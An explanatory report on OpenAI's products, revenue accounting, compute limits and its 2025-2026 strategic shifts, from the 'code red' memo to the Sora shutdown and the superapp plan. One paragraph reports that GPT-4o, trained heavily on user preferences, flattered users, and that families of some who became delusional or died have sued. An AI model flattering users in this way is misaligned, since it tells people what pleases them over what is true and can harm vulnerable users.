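# OpenAI's 2026 shift from Sora to a superapp and business customers

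## What does OpenAI sell, and how does it make money?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It trains large AI models and sells access to them, mostly through ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in 2022. It began as a research laboratory, and its stated mission is still to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can) benefits everyone. It has since also become a consumer business with hundreds of millions of users and a very large buyer of data-center capacity. In a staff message that OpenAI (2025) published in May of that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that each of these efforts "could be its own large company".

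Altman was still chief executive in March 2026. Fidji Simo, who used to run the grocery-delivery company Instacart, reported to him as CEO of Applications, the part of OpenAI that turns research into products and sells them. Greg Brockman, a cofounder, was president and spent much of his time on securing computing power. Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, told Fortune (2025) that Brockman's insistence on thinking big was essential to a chip deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Sarah Friar was chief financial officer, and Denise Dresser was chief revenue officer, in charge of sales to businesses. OpenAI had hired Dresser from the office-messaging company Slack in December 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

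OpenAI's main rivals are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, which makes the Gemini models and owns the dominant search engine and web browser.

### The products in early 2026

ChatGPT answers questions, drafts text, searches the web and makes images. Anyone can use it free within limits. OpenAI also sold three personal subscriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists the US prices as $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro. Go allowed ten times as many messages as the free version, and Plus and Pro added stronger models and higher limits. Employers could buy Business and Enterprise plans for their staff. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the free version and Go, but not in the more expensive plans. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), users on either tier could turn the ads off if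 they accepted fewer free messages a day.

OpenAI sells other companies access to its models through an API (application programming interface). A shop or a bank, for example, can build a model into its own app, which sends text to the model and gets a reply. OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Its price page for *GPT-5.4*, its leading model in March 2026, lists $2.50 per million tokens of input (what the customer sends) and $15 per million tokens of output (what the model writes).

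Codex is a coding agent. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers, an agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. A programmer describes a change, and Codex reads the existing files, writes the code, runs it and fixes what fails. OpenAI launched Codex in April 2025 and gave it a desktop app in February 2026, which it presents in *Introducing the Codex app* as a place to direct several agents at once. Paid ChatGPT plans from Plus upward included Codex use within a limit, and customers could buy credits to go beyond it. For a while, OpenAI let free and Go users try it too. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* that the app arrived amid growing competition from Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent.

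Atlas was a web browser with ChatGPT built in. It could answer questions about the page the user was viewing, and in "agent mode" it could open tabs and click through sites, for example to fill a grocery cart. OpenAI offered the browser free to Mac users but limited agent mode to Plus, Pro and Business customers (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025), so any income from Atlas had to come through those plans. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google*, described the larger aim as making ChatGPT the place where people start when they go online.

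Sora was the name of both a model that generates video with sound and a social app for sharing the videos. Users typed a description and got a short clip. They could also record themselves once and put their likeness into scenes. The app was free at launch, with use limited by OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says the Sora team's only plan for income was to let people pay for an extra video when demand exceeded the available computing power.

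### Who pays

Nearly all of OpenAI's consumer income comes from individual subscriptions. Its enterprise income comes from businesses that pay for staff plans and for use of the models in their own software. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) said enterprise made up more than 40% of its revenue. Total revenue was $2 billion a month, so businesses paid more than $800 million a month and consumers a little under $1.2 billion.

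ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at that point and just over 50 million subscribers, so roughly one user in eighteen paid. The rest cost OpenAI money each time they asked a question. Advertising is a way to earn money from them, but it was still a tiny share of revenue. OpenAI reported that its advertising pilot had reached a rate of $100 million a year in under six weeks, which is less than half a percent of total revenue.

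The more important difference between the two kinds of income is that heavier use mostly adds costs on the consumer side, while it mostly adds sales on the enterprise side. A Plus subscriber pays $20 whether he asks ten questions in a month or a thousand. Each extra question uses computing power but brings in no more money until he hits a limit or moves to a more expensive plan. An API customer who sends ten times as much text gets a bill about ten times as large. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, described the workplace plans as combining a subscription for each team with usage-based charges.

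Consumer and business use overlap somewhat. A freelance programmer who runs Codex on a personal Plus plan is doing paid work on a consumer subscription. OpenAI had more than a million business customers by December 2025, including Walmart and Morgan Stanley, but plenty of work must also have gone through personal accounts.

### Why an agent uses more than a chat

A short chatbot exchange might have a 200-token question and a 600-token answer. At the GPT-5.4 prices above, a business would pay about one cent for it.

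In a demonstration that OpenAI published with the Codex app, its staff asked Codex to make a racing game with eight tracks, a set of characters and items to use during the race. Codex wrote the game, played it to look for faults, and kept adding to it, while an automatic process repeatedly sent it stock instructions, such as to find and build missing features. This single request from one person used more than 7 million tokens, as much text as nearly 9,000 of the short exchanges.

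What would that cost a paying customer? It depends on the mix, which OpenAI did not publish. If all 7 million tokens were new output, the GPT-5.4 price would be $105. But agents mostly reread. At each step the model takes in the instructions again, along with the files and the results of what it has done so far, and only then writes the next piece. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price, 25 cents per million tokens, for input that it has recently processed and stored. If everything fell into that class the bill would be $1.75. The true figure would lie in between, probably nearer the bottom, and even the bottom is well over a hundred times the price of the chat. (The game was made before GPT-5.4 came out, so these sums only show the scale.)

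Ordinary office tasks can follow the same pattern as the game. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, Dresser (2026) describes an agent used by her own sales team. It researches each company that makes an enquiry, scores it, writes to the promising ones and updates the customer database. Each step is a separate round of reading and writing, and the agent repeats them all for the next enquiry without supervision. It can run all night, whereas a person chatting stops when they are tired or have their answer.

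Heavy users of agents will pay far more than casual users, because the agent does work that would otherwise take up somebody's day. But under a flat monthly price, the computing power they use can easily cost more than their subscription, which is presumably why OpenAI put limits on Codex and sold credits for further use.

### One supply of chips

In the AI industry, compute means the chips and data-center capacity needed to train and run AI models. Running a trained model to answer users is called inference. OpenAI needs compute for training, for inference, and for the experiments its researchers run to learn how to build the next model. "Compute is the scarcest resource in AI," Friar wrote in January 2026, and she published figures to show how closely OpenAI's income had followed its compute. She measured compute in gigawatts, the electrical power that the data centers draw. The last column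 below is simple division.

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar concluded from this close fit that more compute in those years would have brought customers and income faster. That may well be right, but three data points can't establish it. A company also rents more capacity when its sales rise, so the causation could run in either direction. Both Friar and Brockman also had reason to stress scarcity, since OpenAI was raising enormous sums to pay for data centers. Brockman complained in a company video that demand for things like image generation made it hard to launch new features and invest in research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* treated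 his complaint partly as a justification for the data center spending.

Still, the basic constraint is hard to doubt, because nobody can buy a gigawatt of computing capacity at short notice. Building the site, connecting the power and making the chips all take time, and Friar noted that OpenAI must commit to capacity years in advance. The AMD deal of October 2025 covered about six gigawatts, three times OpenAI's total capacity that year, with delivery planned over several years. Until then, OpenAI has only the capacity its earlier contracts provide, so if demand jumps in a given month, it can slow its services, tighten user limits or take chips from other work.

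That last option puts the products in competition with each other for chips. A chip generating a video for a free Sora user can't at the same time run Codex for a company paying by the token, or train the next model. The chips aren't completely interchangeable. Friar described training the most advanced models on premium hardware and serving large volumes of routine requests on cheaper machines, so freeing up one kind doesn't always help with the other. But in March 2026 OpenAI's training and most of its inference both ran on Nvidia chips, so the company had a lot of room to move work around.

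Research is the easiest use of compute to cut because it brings in no money this month, but it is perhaps the most dangerous to cut because next year's products depend on it. In an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman named two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its user, and said that OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those. He added that dividing compute within the company was getting harder over time.

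Agents make the compute shortage worse because each agent user could need as much compute as a great many people chatting. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, an account of a conference appearance in June 2026, Brockman estimated that 10 to 20 million people were using such agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT. If a tenth of ChatGPT's users started using agents, the number of agent users would rise at least fivefold.

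### How to read the revenue figures

Most of the figures for OpenAI's income are annualized revenue, meaning revenue from a recent short period scaled up to twelve months. When OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, it reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualized. It had not taken in that much in any actual year, but would if revenue stayed at that level for twelve months. The figure also doesn't account for costs.

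Annualized revenue differs greatly from actual sales for a company growing this fast, and Friar's figures in the table are annualized too. If they describe the rate at the end of each year, OpenAI went from about $0.5 billion a month at the end of 2024 to about $1.7 billion a month at the end of 2025. If that rise was steady, its actual sales in 2025 were around $13 billion, well below the $20 billion headline figure.

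There is no standard way to annualize revenue. Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies may extrapolate from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell her which method it uses. The Decoder, summarizing a report by the technology publication The Information, described the method as multiplying four weeks of revenue by thirteen, which gave about $25 billion. Rounding or a slightly different four weeks would account for the difference from $24 billion. Other figures are less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had been earning $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024, or $4 billion annualized. Two months earlier, Friar had given $6 billion for the same year.

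OpenAI's revenue is also hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. Many businesses buy AI models from the cloud provider that already rents them computing power, such as Microsoft or Amazon. When a customer spends $1 on OpenAI's models this way, OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20 cents, people familiar with the matter told Semafor in April 2026. Anthropic counts the full dollar spent on its models and treats the cloud provider's share as a cost. These figures are called net and gross revenue, respectively.

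The accounting choice depends on who is selling to the customer. Anthropic regards itself as the seller and the cloud company as its sales channel, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the seller of what Microsoft's cloud customers buy. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reported that neither approach is necessarily wrong, and that two companies with the same business can reach different answers depending on their contracts. One of Semafor's sources estimated that gross accounting would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue, about a third of the total at the time. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* warns that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue relative to OpenAI's. If both companies reported $24 billion, OpenAI's customers would probably have spent more.

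## What strategy did OpenAI follow from 2025 to early 2026?

For most of 2025 OpenAI kept adding products. By the end of October it had a video network, a web browser, a shopping service, a platform for other companies' apps and a hardware project. Altman had described this approach as "a bet on a series of startups", according to CTech's *Code red*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. In December Altman told staff to put several projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Two months later the company turned toward agents.

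### The expansion of 2025

Altman already thought of OpenAI as a consumer company in early 2025. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he hinted that the company would offer a growing bundle of consumer products and a single OpenAI account alongside its API business.

On 7 May 2025, Sam Altman announced that Fidji Simo would run Applications. In a message published by OpenAI, he wrote that she would help the company's "traditional" functions grow while he spent more of his time on research, compute and safety. He also wrote that OpenAI was growing fast enough to take on all its large projects at once. Simo's background suggested that income might come from advertising. She had been a senior executive at Meta, which depends on advertising, and then took Instacart public and led a major push to expand its advertising revenue (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji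 Simo for major leadership role*).

The hardware project began the same month, when OpenAI bought former Apple designer Jony Ive's startup. Altman wanted a device that people would carry instead of a smartphone, according to *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). OpenAI would presumably make money by selling the device, but it had nothing to sell yet. Ive said in November 2025 that the first version would be out in less than two years. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* later cited court filings that ruled out shipping before February 2027.

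Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT, followed on 29 September. A user who asked for running shoes under $100, for example, would see products from across the web. If the shop supported the feature, the user could tap "Buy" and confirm the order, address and payment. ChatGPT then passed the details to the shop. If the shop accepted the order, it charged the customer through its usual payment company and sent the goods. The service started with US sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, and OpenAI promised to add more than a million merchants that use the shop software Shopify.

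OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes Instant Checkout as a first step toward having ChatGPT help people buy things as well as find them. Shoppers paid nothing extra, and merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase. The announcement says that products with Instant Checkout got no preference in the results, but that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether they had enabled it. This gave merchants some reason to sign up beyond convenience.

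OpenAI launched the Sora app that same month. It had social features like TikTok's, and OpenAI had no plan to make money from it other than charging for extra videos. The app reached the top of Apple's download chart, then lost popularity over the following months.

In October 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside apps. A property site, for example, could offer part of its search inside a ChatGPT conversation, so users didn't have to visit the site. Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, describes the thinking in *How will OpenAI compete?*. Late in 2025 Altman presented OpenAI as a platform, which he defined, borrowing from Bill Gates, as something that creates more value for its partners than for its owner. OpenAI would benefit mostly indirectly. If people used their ChatGPT account to link these services, they would find it harder to leave, and developers would have to go where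 the users were. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that each new user makes the product more valuable to everyone else on it.

Atlas came out later in October, with a similar aim and no income except through the paid plans.

None of these launches was likely to bring in much money soon. The fee on purchases was small, the video charge applied only at busy times, and the device was years off. Meanwhile, OpenAI had spent the summer and fall signing deals for data centers and chips worth up to $1.4 trillion. It gave no timeline for that total. In February, Evans (2026) reported that OpenAI was now telling investors it would spend $600 billion by 2030. Even the lower figure averages about $120 billion a year, six times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025.

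### The "code red" of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red", Silicon Valley's term for an emergency in which employees put less important work aside to focus on one problem. The Information first reported the memo, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed it, citing people familiar with the matter. OpenAI's executives soon discussed it in public.

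The immediate cause was Google, whose image generator, Nano Banana, had gone viral after its release in August and briefly lifted the Gemini app above ChatGPT to the top of the app store. Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. In mid-November, Google released Gemini 3 and immediately added it to its search engine. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman had already warned staff of "rough vibes" before the memo.

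ChatGPT was still well ahead of Gemini. It had more than 800 million weekly users, while Google reported Gemini's monthly users, so the gap was larger than it looked. But in November, visits to ChatGPT's website fell to 5.84 billion, while visits to Gemini's rose by 14%.

OpenAI may also have had trouble with pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict text from enormous amounts of data. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford reported rumors that many of OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had produced models no better than the old ones. Google said that better pretraining was part of what made Gemini 3 good. Altman lent the rumors some support in August 2026, when he told TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be, "specifically on pretraining in research" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, 2026).

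#### What Altman postponed

Altman delayed advertising, agents for shopping and health care, and a personal assistant called Pulse, though SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he did not intend to scrap them. He also wanted to pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reproduced.

Kahn and colleagues point out that OpenAI was counting on advertising and shopping, and to a lesser extent agents, to help it break even by 2030. Altman was giving up income he expected soon from these in order to protect the product that everything else depended on.

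In his memo, Altman called for improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which meant training the model more heavily on which answers ordinary users prefer. He wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. OpenAI had relied on user preferences before with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that drew people back to ChatGPT in large numbers. The model also flattered users, and families of some who became delusional or killed themselves have sued the company. OpenAI says it has since changed its training to avoid giving user feedback too much weight.

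The Journal reported in December that the memo was part of an older argument inside OpenAI. Simo and Friar had pushed for more resources for ChatGPT, while many researchers cared more about "reasoning" models, which work through hard problems slowly and at great expense but add little for everyday tasks such as writing an email. That month, Altman prioritized ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the two aims conflicted.

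#### What OpenAI released, and how long it lasted

GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks in fields such as law and accounting, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time. GPT-5, released in August, scored 38.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.3%. It's doubtful how much the code red contributed to this result. Simo told reporters that the extra resources helped but that the model had been in development for months. Outside customers had already been testing it for several weeks. According to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), this would mean that OpenAI had finished the model before Altman wrote the memo. Some employees had wanted more time to improve it, but executives overruled them.

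OpenAI then released a new image model on 16 December. According to OpenAI, it edited pictures more precisely than its predecessor and worked up to four times faster (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI releases new image model*). OpenAI planned to end the code red after one more release in January, which was meant to bring better images, more speed and a better personality.

Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that, by the time GPT-5.2 came out, Altman expected to leave the code red by January and Google's model had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared. At least one of the delayed projects came back before the eight weeks from the memo ended on 26 January 2026. OpenAI announced its advertising test on 16 January.

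On 6 February Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. CNBC obtained the message, and Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026) reported the figure. The code red may have contributed, but it is unclear how much, because students and office workers also return from their holidays in January and Altman had a strong incentive to give his staff good news.

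The Financial Times spoke to ten current and former employees and reported that senior staff had left as OpenAI moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, as Gülen (2026) recounts in *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI*. One of them was Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led the development of OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Such alarms were fairly routine at OpenAI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the leadership had used them before. OpenAI had declared earlier ones in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. In 2025 it also declared two milder "code oranges", one in the spring over ChatGPT's flattery and one in October to speed up its growth. PC Gamer reported that Altman guessed OpenAI would keep declaring code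 reds once or twice a year for a long time.

The December code red narrowed OpenAI's work toward a mass-market chatbot, pausing Sora and delaying agents. It was not the start of the 2026 shift, because three months later OpenAI put agents and business customers first.

### Advertising and agents in early 2026

OpenAI put off advertising several times during 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). In January 2026 it announced a test of ads in ChatGPT, and Simo explained the terms in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). A labeled ad would appear below an answer if a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. Advertisers would not see what users wrote or influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18 or near topics such as health or politics. The test began in the United States on 9 February.

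Simo said the purpose of ads was to fund wider access, so that more people could use ChatGPT free or with looser limits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) put more weight on money, describing OpenAI as wanting more varied revenue before a possible IPO. Evans adds a strategic motive. The best models are too expensive to give away, so most people have never used them regularly. If ads paid for better models in the free version, those people might come to rely on ChatGPT. Evans isn't convinced that they would, because a better model may not help people who can't think of anything to ask it in a given week.

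The move toward agents grew out of a gap that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described during the code red. OpenAI sold ChatGPT to office workers and the API to programmers, but it lacked products in between that an employee could direct and that were also deeply connected to the employer's systems. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, reported that one of Lightcap's examples was a coding assistant with access to the employer's code.

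The Codex desktop app was a product of this kind. OpenAI released it in February 2026, around the same time as GPT-5.3 Codex, a new coding model. By early March more than a million people had downloaded the app. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company was presenting Codex to businesses as a way to start using agents more generally. These are OpenAI's own numbers, and they date from the trial period for free and Go users, so they are weak evidence of how many people would pay.

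Also in February, OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, an open-source program that had excited programmers that winter. OpenClaw turns an AI model into a personal agent that can act for its user across apps and services. Axios interpreted the hire as a sign of the turn toward agents, and added that OpenAI was trying to catch up.

### Lack of focus, or a search for something durable?

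OpenAI seems to have tried to do too much in 2025, and its own people have said so. Lightcap called it a company "doing a bazillion things" and found the code red refreshing. An employee who worked on ChatGPT and the coding tools told Fortune that they had been getting distracted. In August 2026 Altman spoke of "missteps" in product direction, and The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he admitted to being bad at killing good ideas to protect great ones.

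An executive who has just cut several projects will naturally say that the company needed focus, so accounts of how OpenAI worked from day to day are better evidence than admissions like these. Current and former employees told the Journal that managers often moved computing capacity between teams at the last minute. The Sora team sat in the research division even though it ran one of OpenAI's most prominent consumer products. Simo described researchers coming to her after months of work with something "pretty cool" and asking how she would use it in ChatGPT or the business products. A company that works this way will tend to launch whatever its researchers invent, whether or not the launches fit together.

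Evans agrees that the result was a mess. He summarizes OpenAI's approach as "everything, all at once, yesterday", and suspects that in some projects OpenAI copied successful platforms without understanding why they had worked. But he thinks the company was responding to a real problem. About half a dozen organizations make leading models of roughly equal ability, and they overtake one another every few weeks, so OpenAI can't count on having the best model for long. It is also hard to make a chatbot distinctive, because to most users it is a box for typing and a box for reading answers. When products are this similar, customers tend to choose the brand they know or whatever is built into the things they already use. That favors Google, which has nine products with more than a billion users each.

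Evans argues that OpenAI's great asset, its number of users, is weaker than it looks. Few of them pay, and by OpenAI's own figures 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. This probably overstates the weakness somewhat, since many of them joined partway through the year. On Evans's account, OpenAI needed something that rivals could not simply match, but didn't know what it would be. In his newsletter of 22 March 2026, he describes the browser, the app platforms, the video app and the device as experiments to find "something more durable than a commodity model".

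Some of what Altman said at the time fits this well. Someone who bets on a series of startups expects most to fail and one or two to pay for the rest. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, the interviewer asked whether one company might take the whole consumer market for AI, and Altman replied, "I would bet not." Someone who believes that has good reason to look for other ways to keep customers. OpenAI also changed direction, concentrating on ChatGPT in December and on coding and business in March, which suggests it still didn't know which of its products would last.

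Some evidence also counts against Evans's view. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that OpenAI spent years pursuing "any and all" AI projects at Altman's urging, encouraged by plentiful money and a reputation for being years ahead of everyone else. If so, OpenAI worked this way before it had the problem the approach was supposed to solve, and did so more from confidence than from worry about rivals. The comparison with startups is also misleading in one respect. Startups raise their own money and rent their own chips, so one that fails does little harm to the others, whereas every experiment at OpenAI took computing capacity from ChatGPT, Codex or research.

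Both readings are probably partly true, in that OpenAI had a good reason to experiment but did it in a disorderly way. They differ most over what cutting the projects could achieve. If the problem was a lack of focus, closing some of them would fix much of it, whereas if Evans is right, OpenAI would save compute but still lack a lasting advantage. He also doubts that the platform plan would have provided one, because a developer who builds an app for ChatGPT can build nearly the same app for Gemini with little extra work.

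## What did OpenAI decide in March and April 2026?

OpenAI made most of its decisions in March 2026 and carried them out in April. By the end of March, its leaders had told staff to put coding and business users first, announced that one desktop application would replace three, and said that Sora would close. In April, several executives changed jobs or left, the science division lost its independence, and the Sora app stopped working. OpenAI announced some of this itself, but much of the rest became public only because insiders passed memos and remarks to journalists.

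### The staff meeting and the memo

Fidji Simo set out the new direction at a staff meeting in the second week of March, and the Wall Street Journal reported her remarks on 16 March. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. She wanted OpenAI to focus on productivity, above all for businesses, and to win back its lead among programmers and corporate customers. She told staff that Anthropic's success should be a "wake-up call".

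Arámburo (2026) reported in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* that, after the meeting, Altman and Mark Chen were still looking at which areas to give less priority and expected to tell staff in the coming weeks. OpenAI declined to comment.

CNBC obtained a partial transcript of the same meeting. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications* summarizes Simo's plan as turning customers into heavy users of compute by making ChatGPT a productivity tool. Such customers pay more, but OpenAI had to find the chips to serve them.

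Simo also said that OpenAI was acting as if it were in a code red, but that she saw little sense in declaring codes for everything. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) left out the negative in her second remark, so she appears to recommend declaring codes for everything.

On 19 March the Journal reported on an internal memo in which Simo wrote that OpenAI had been spreading its work across too many apps and "stacks", the layers of software underneath an app. The company would therefore combine ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser in a desktop "superapp". This time OpenAI confirmed the story the same day. In Reuters' *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience* (2026), a spokesperson said that Greg Brockman would temporarily oversee the product overhaul, while Simo led the sales team that would market the new app. TechSpot (2026)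 reported that Simo was in charge of the superapp with Brockman assisting, but the spokesperson's account is better evidence.

Simo defended the decision on X that day. She wrote that companies need phases of exploration and phases of refocus, and that they should double down when a new bet starts to work, as Codex had.

### The announcements of 24 and 31 March

On Tuesday, 24 March, Altman told staff that OpenAI would wind down every product that used its video models. Sora's account on X posted a short farewell the same day, thanking users and promising dates for the end of the app and the API. A spokesperson told Axios that the Sora website would close too (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Altman also told staff that ChatGPT would not have video, but the farewell post did not mention this.

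Executives had been debating Sora's future for some time, but the decision surprised some of the people working on Sora, who learned of it that morning, according to The News. OpenAI had updated Sora's content policies only the day before. Seven weeks earlier, Simo had said on a podcast that the company was "excited about what we're seeing" from Sora and had hinted at bringing video to ChatGPT, according to *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Heath, 2026). The closure also ended a planned partnership with Disney, which had agreed to license its characters and invest $1 billion but had not yet paid anything.

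At the same time, Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security to focus on fundraising, supply chains and data center construction, The Information reported. Chen took over safety, and Brockman took over security. Simo's title changed from CEO of Applications to CEO of AGI Deployment, which Heath described as "essentially everything else". Altman also told staff that OpenAI had finished pretraining its next model, code-named Spud, and expected it to be very strong.

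On 31 March, OpenAI announced that it had closed its $122 billion funding round. In the same statement, it described the superapp as a single product for chat, coding, browsing and agents, and gave its public reasons for building it.

Sora's users had about a month to save their videos. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 26 April as the end date for the app and website and 24 September for the API, so companies that had built Sora into their own software got six months' notice.

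### What OpenAI cut and what it kept

Press accounts of the cuts differ, partly because OpenAI never published a full list. The table shows each project's status at the end of April and the kind of evidence for that status.

| Project | Status at the end of April 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sora app and website | Closed | OpenAI's public notice |
| Sora API | Due to close in September | OpenAI's public notice |
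| Video in ChatGPT | Plan dropped | Leaked message to staff |
| Purchases inside ChatGPT | Scaled back | Press reports |
| Adult mode | Probably dropped or postponed | Passing reference in the press |
| OpenAI for Science | Split up, work continuing | OpenAI spokesperson |
| ChatGPT Health | Kept | OpenAI's statement of 31 March, which lists health as a growth area |
| Hardware | Kept | Altman's public denial of a closure |
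| Robotics research | Kept, with Sora's researchers added | OpenAI spokesperson |
| Image generation | Kept | Brockman's April interview |
| Advertising | Kept | OpenAI's statement of 31 March |

On 17 March, The Decoder was still reporting that OpenAI intended to move video generation from the Sora app into ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled that plan within about a week. SiliconANGLE wrote in *OpenAI says it’s pulling the plug on Sora* (2026) that ChatGPT would "no longer support" video, implying that users already had the feature. Heath instead described it as a planned integration, and Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, also wrote that OpenAI had reversed its plans.

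OpenAI had begun retreating from shopping before Simo's speech. The Information first reported the retreat in early March and later described it as the start of the refocusing. Users had largely ignored Instant Checkout, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More*. On 31 March, however, OpenAI listed commerce among the areas it had expanded into, so it had not given up on shopping entirely.

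There is little evidence about what OpenAI decided on the adult mode, a planned setting that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Citing the Journal, Tech Brew (2026) wrote on 18 March that it was "very much still on" despite technical setbacks and arguments inside the company. About two weeks later, MacStories' *OpenAI Bets Big on Building an Everything App* referred in passing to OpenAI "having abandoned Sora and SmutGPT", the latter a joke name for the adult mode. OpenAI did not mention the mode in its 31 March statement. If MacStories was right, the company must have changed its mind in the second half of March.

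On 17 April, OpenAI dissolved OpenAI for Science, a group that built AI tools for researchers. A spokesperson said that OpenAI was moving the group's work into its model, product and infrastructure teams, Quartz (2026) reported. Prism, its tool for scientists, went to the Codex team. OpenAI was clearly still interested in science, since Brockman's favorite example in his April interview was a physics problem that a model had solved in 12 hours. It wanted to pursue science with its main models and without a separate division.

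Some secondary sources wrongly list advertising among the projects OpenAI shelved in March. A week after the Sora announcement, OpenAI cited its advertising income as a success. The mistake may come from the code red of December 2025, when Altman did delay advertising.

The hardware project survived too. After Simo's speech, rumors spread that OpenAI might shut it down, but Altman quickly denied them. Another project, a social network, does seem to have been dropped. The notes to Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, a joint interview with Altman and Brockman in late April, list "why the social network is dead" as a topic separate from Sora.

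Most of what OpenAI kept either earned money or ran on the same family of models as ChatGPT. Brockman told Kantrowitz that image generation stayed because it was very popular and used the GPT architecture, whereas Sora's models needed a separate line of research. Hardware did neither, though designing a device presumably takes far fewer chips than running a free video service. The purchase of TBPN, a talk show about the technology industry, is harder to explain. OpenAI announced it on 2 April, about three weeks after Simo warned her staff about side quests.

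### The reshuffle of 3 April

On 3 April, Simo told employees in a memo that she was taking "several weeks" of medical leave. She had relapsed with postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition in which the heart races when a person stands up, and she wrote that she had put off tests and treatments since joining OpenAI. The Information first reported the memo, and Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) gives the details from its own copy.

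Brockman took charge of the product organization in Simo's absence. Sarah Friar, Denise Dresser and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, split oversight of business and operations. Friar remained chief financial officer. Kwon's organization took over OpenAI's work with governments.

Brad Lightcap stopped being chief operating officer and moved to "special projects", reporting directly to Altman. One of his main tasks was a proposed joint venture with private equity firms to sell OpenAI's software to businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). Private equity firms own many companies, and an AI developer that wins over one firm may gain all of its companies as customers. Dresser took on most of Lightcap's former duties and remained chief revenue officer, so the person in charge of selling to businesses now also ran much of OpenAI's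 daily operations.

Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down the same day to focus on recovering from cancer. Gary Briggs, who had held the same job at Meta, replaced her temporarily.

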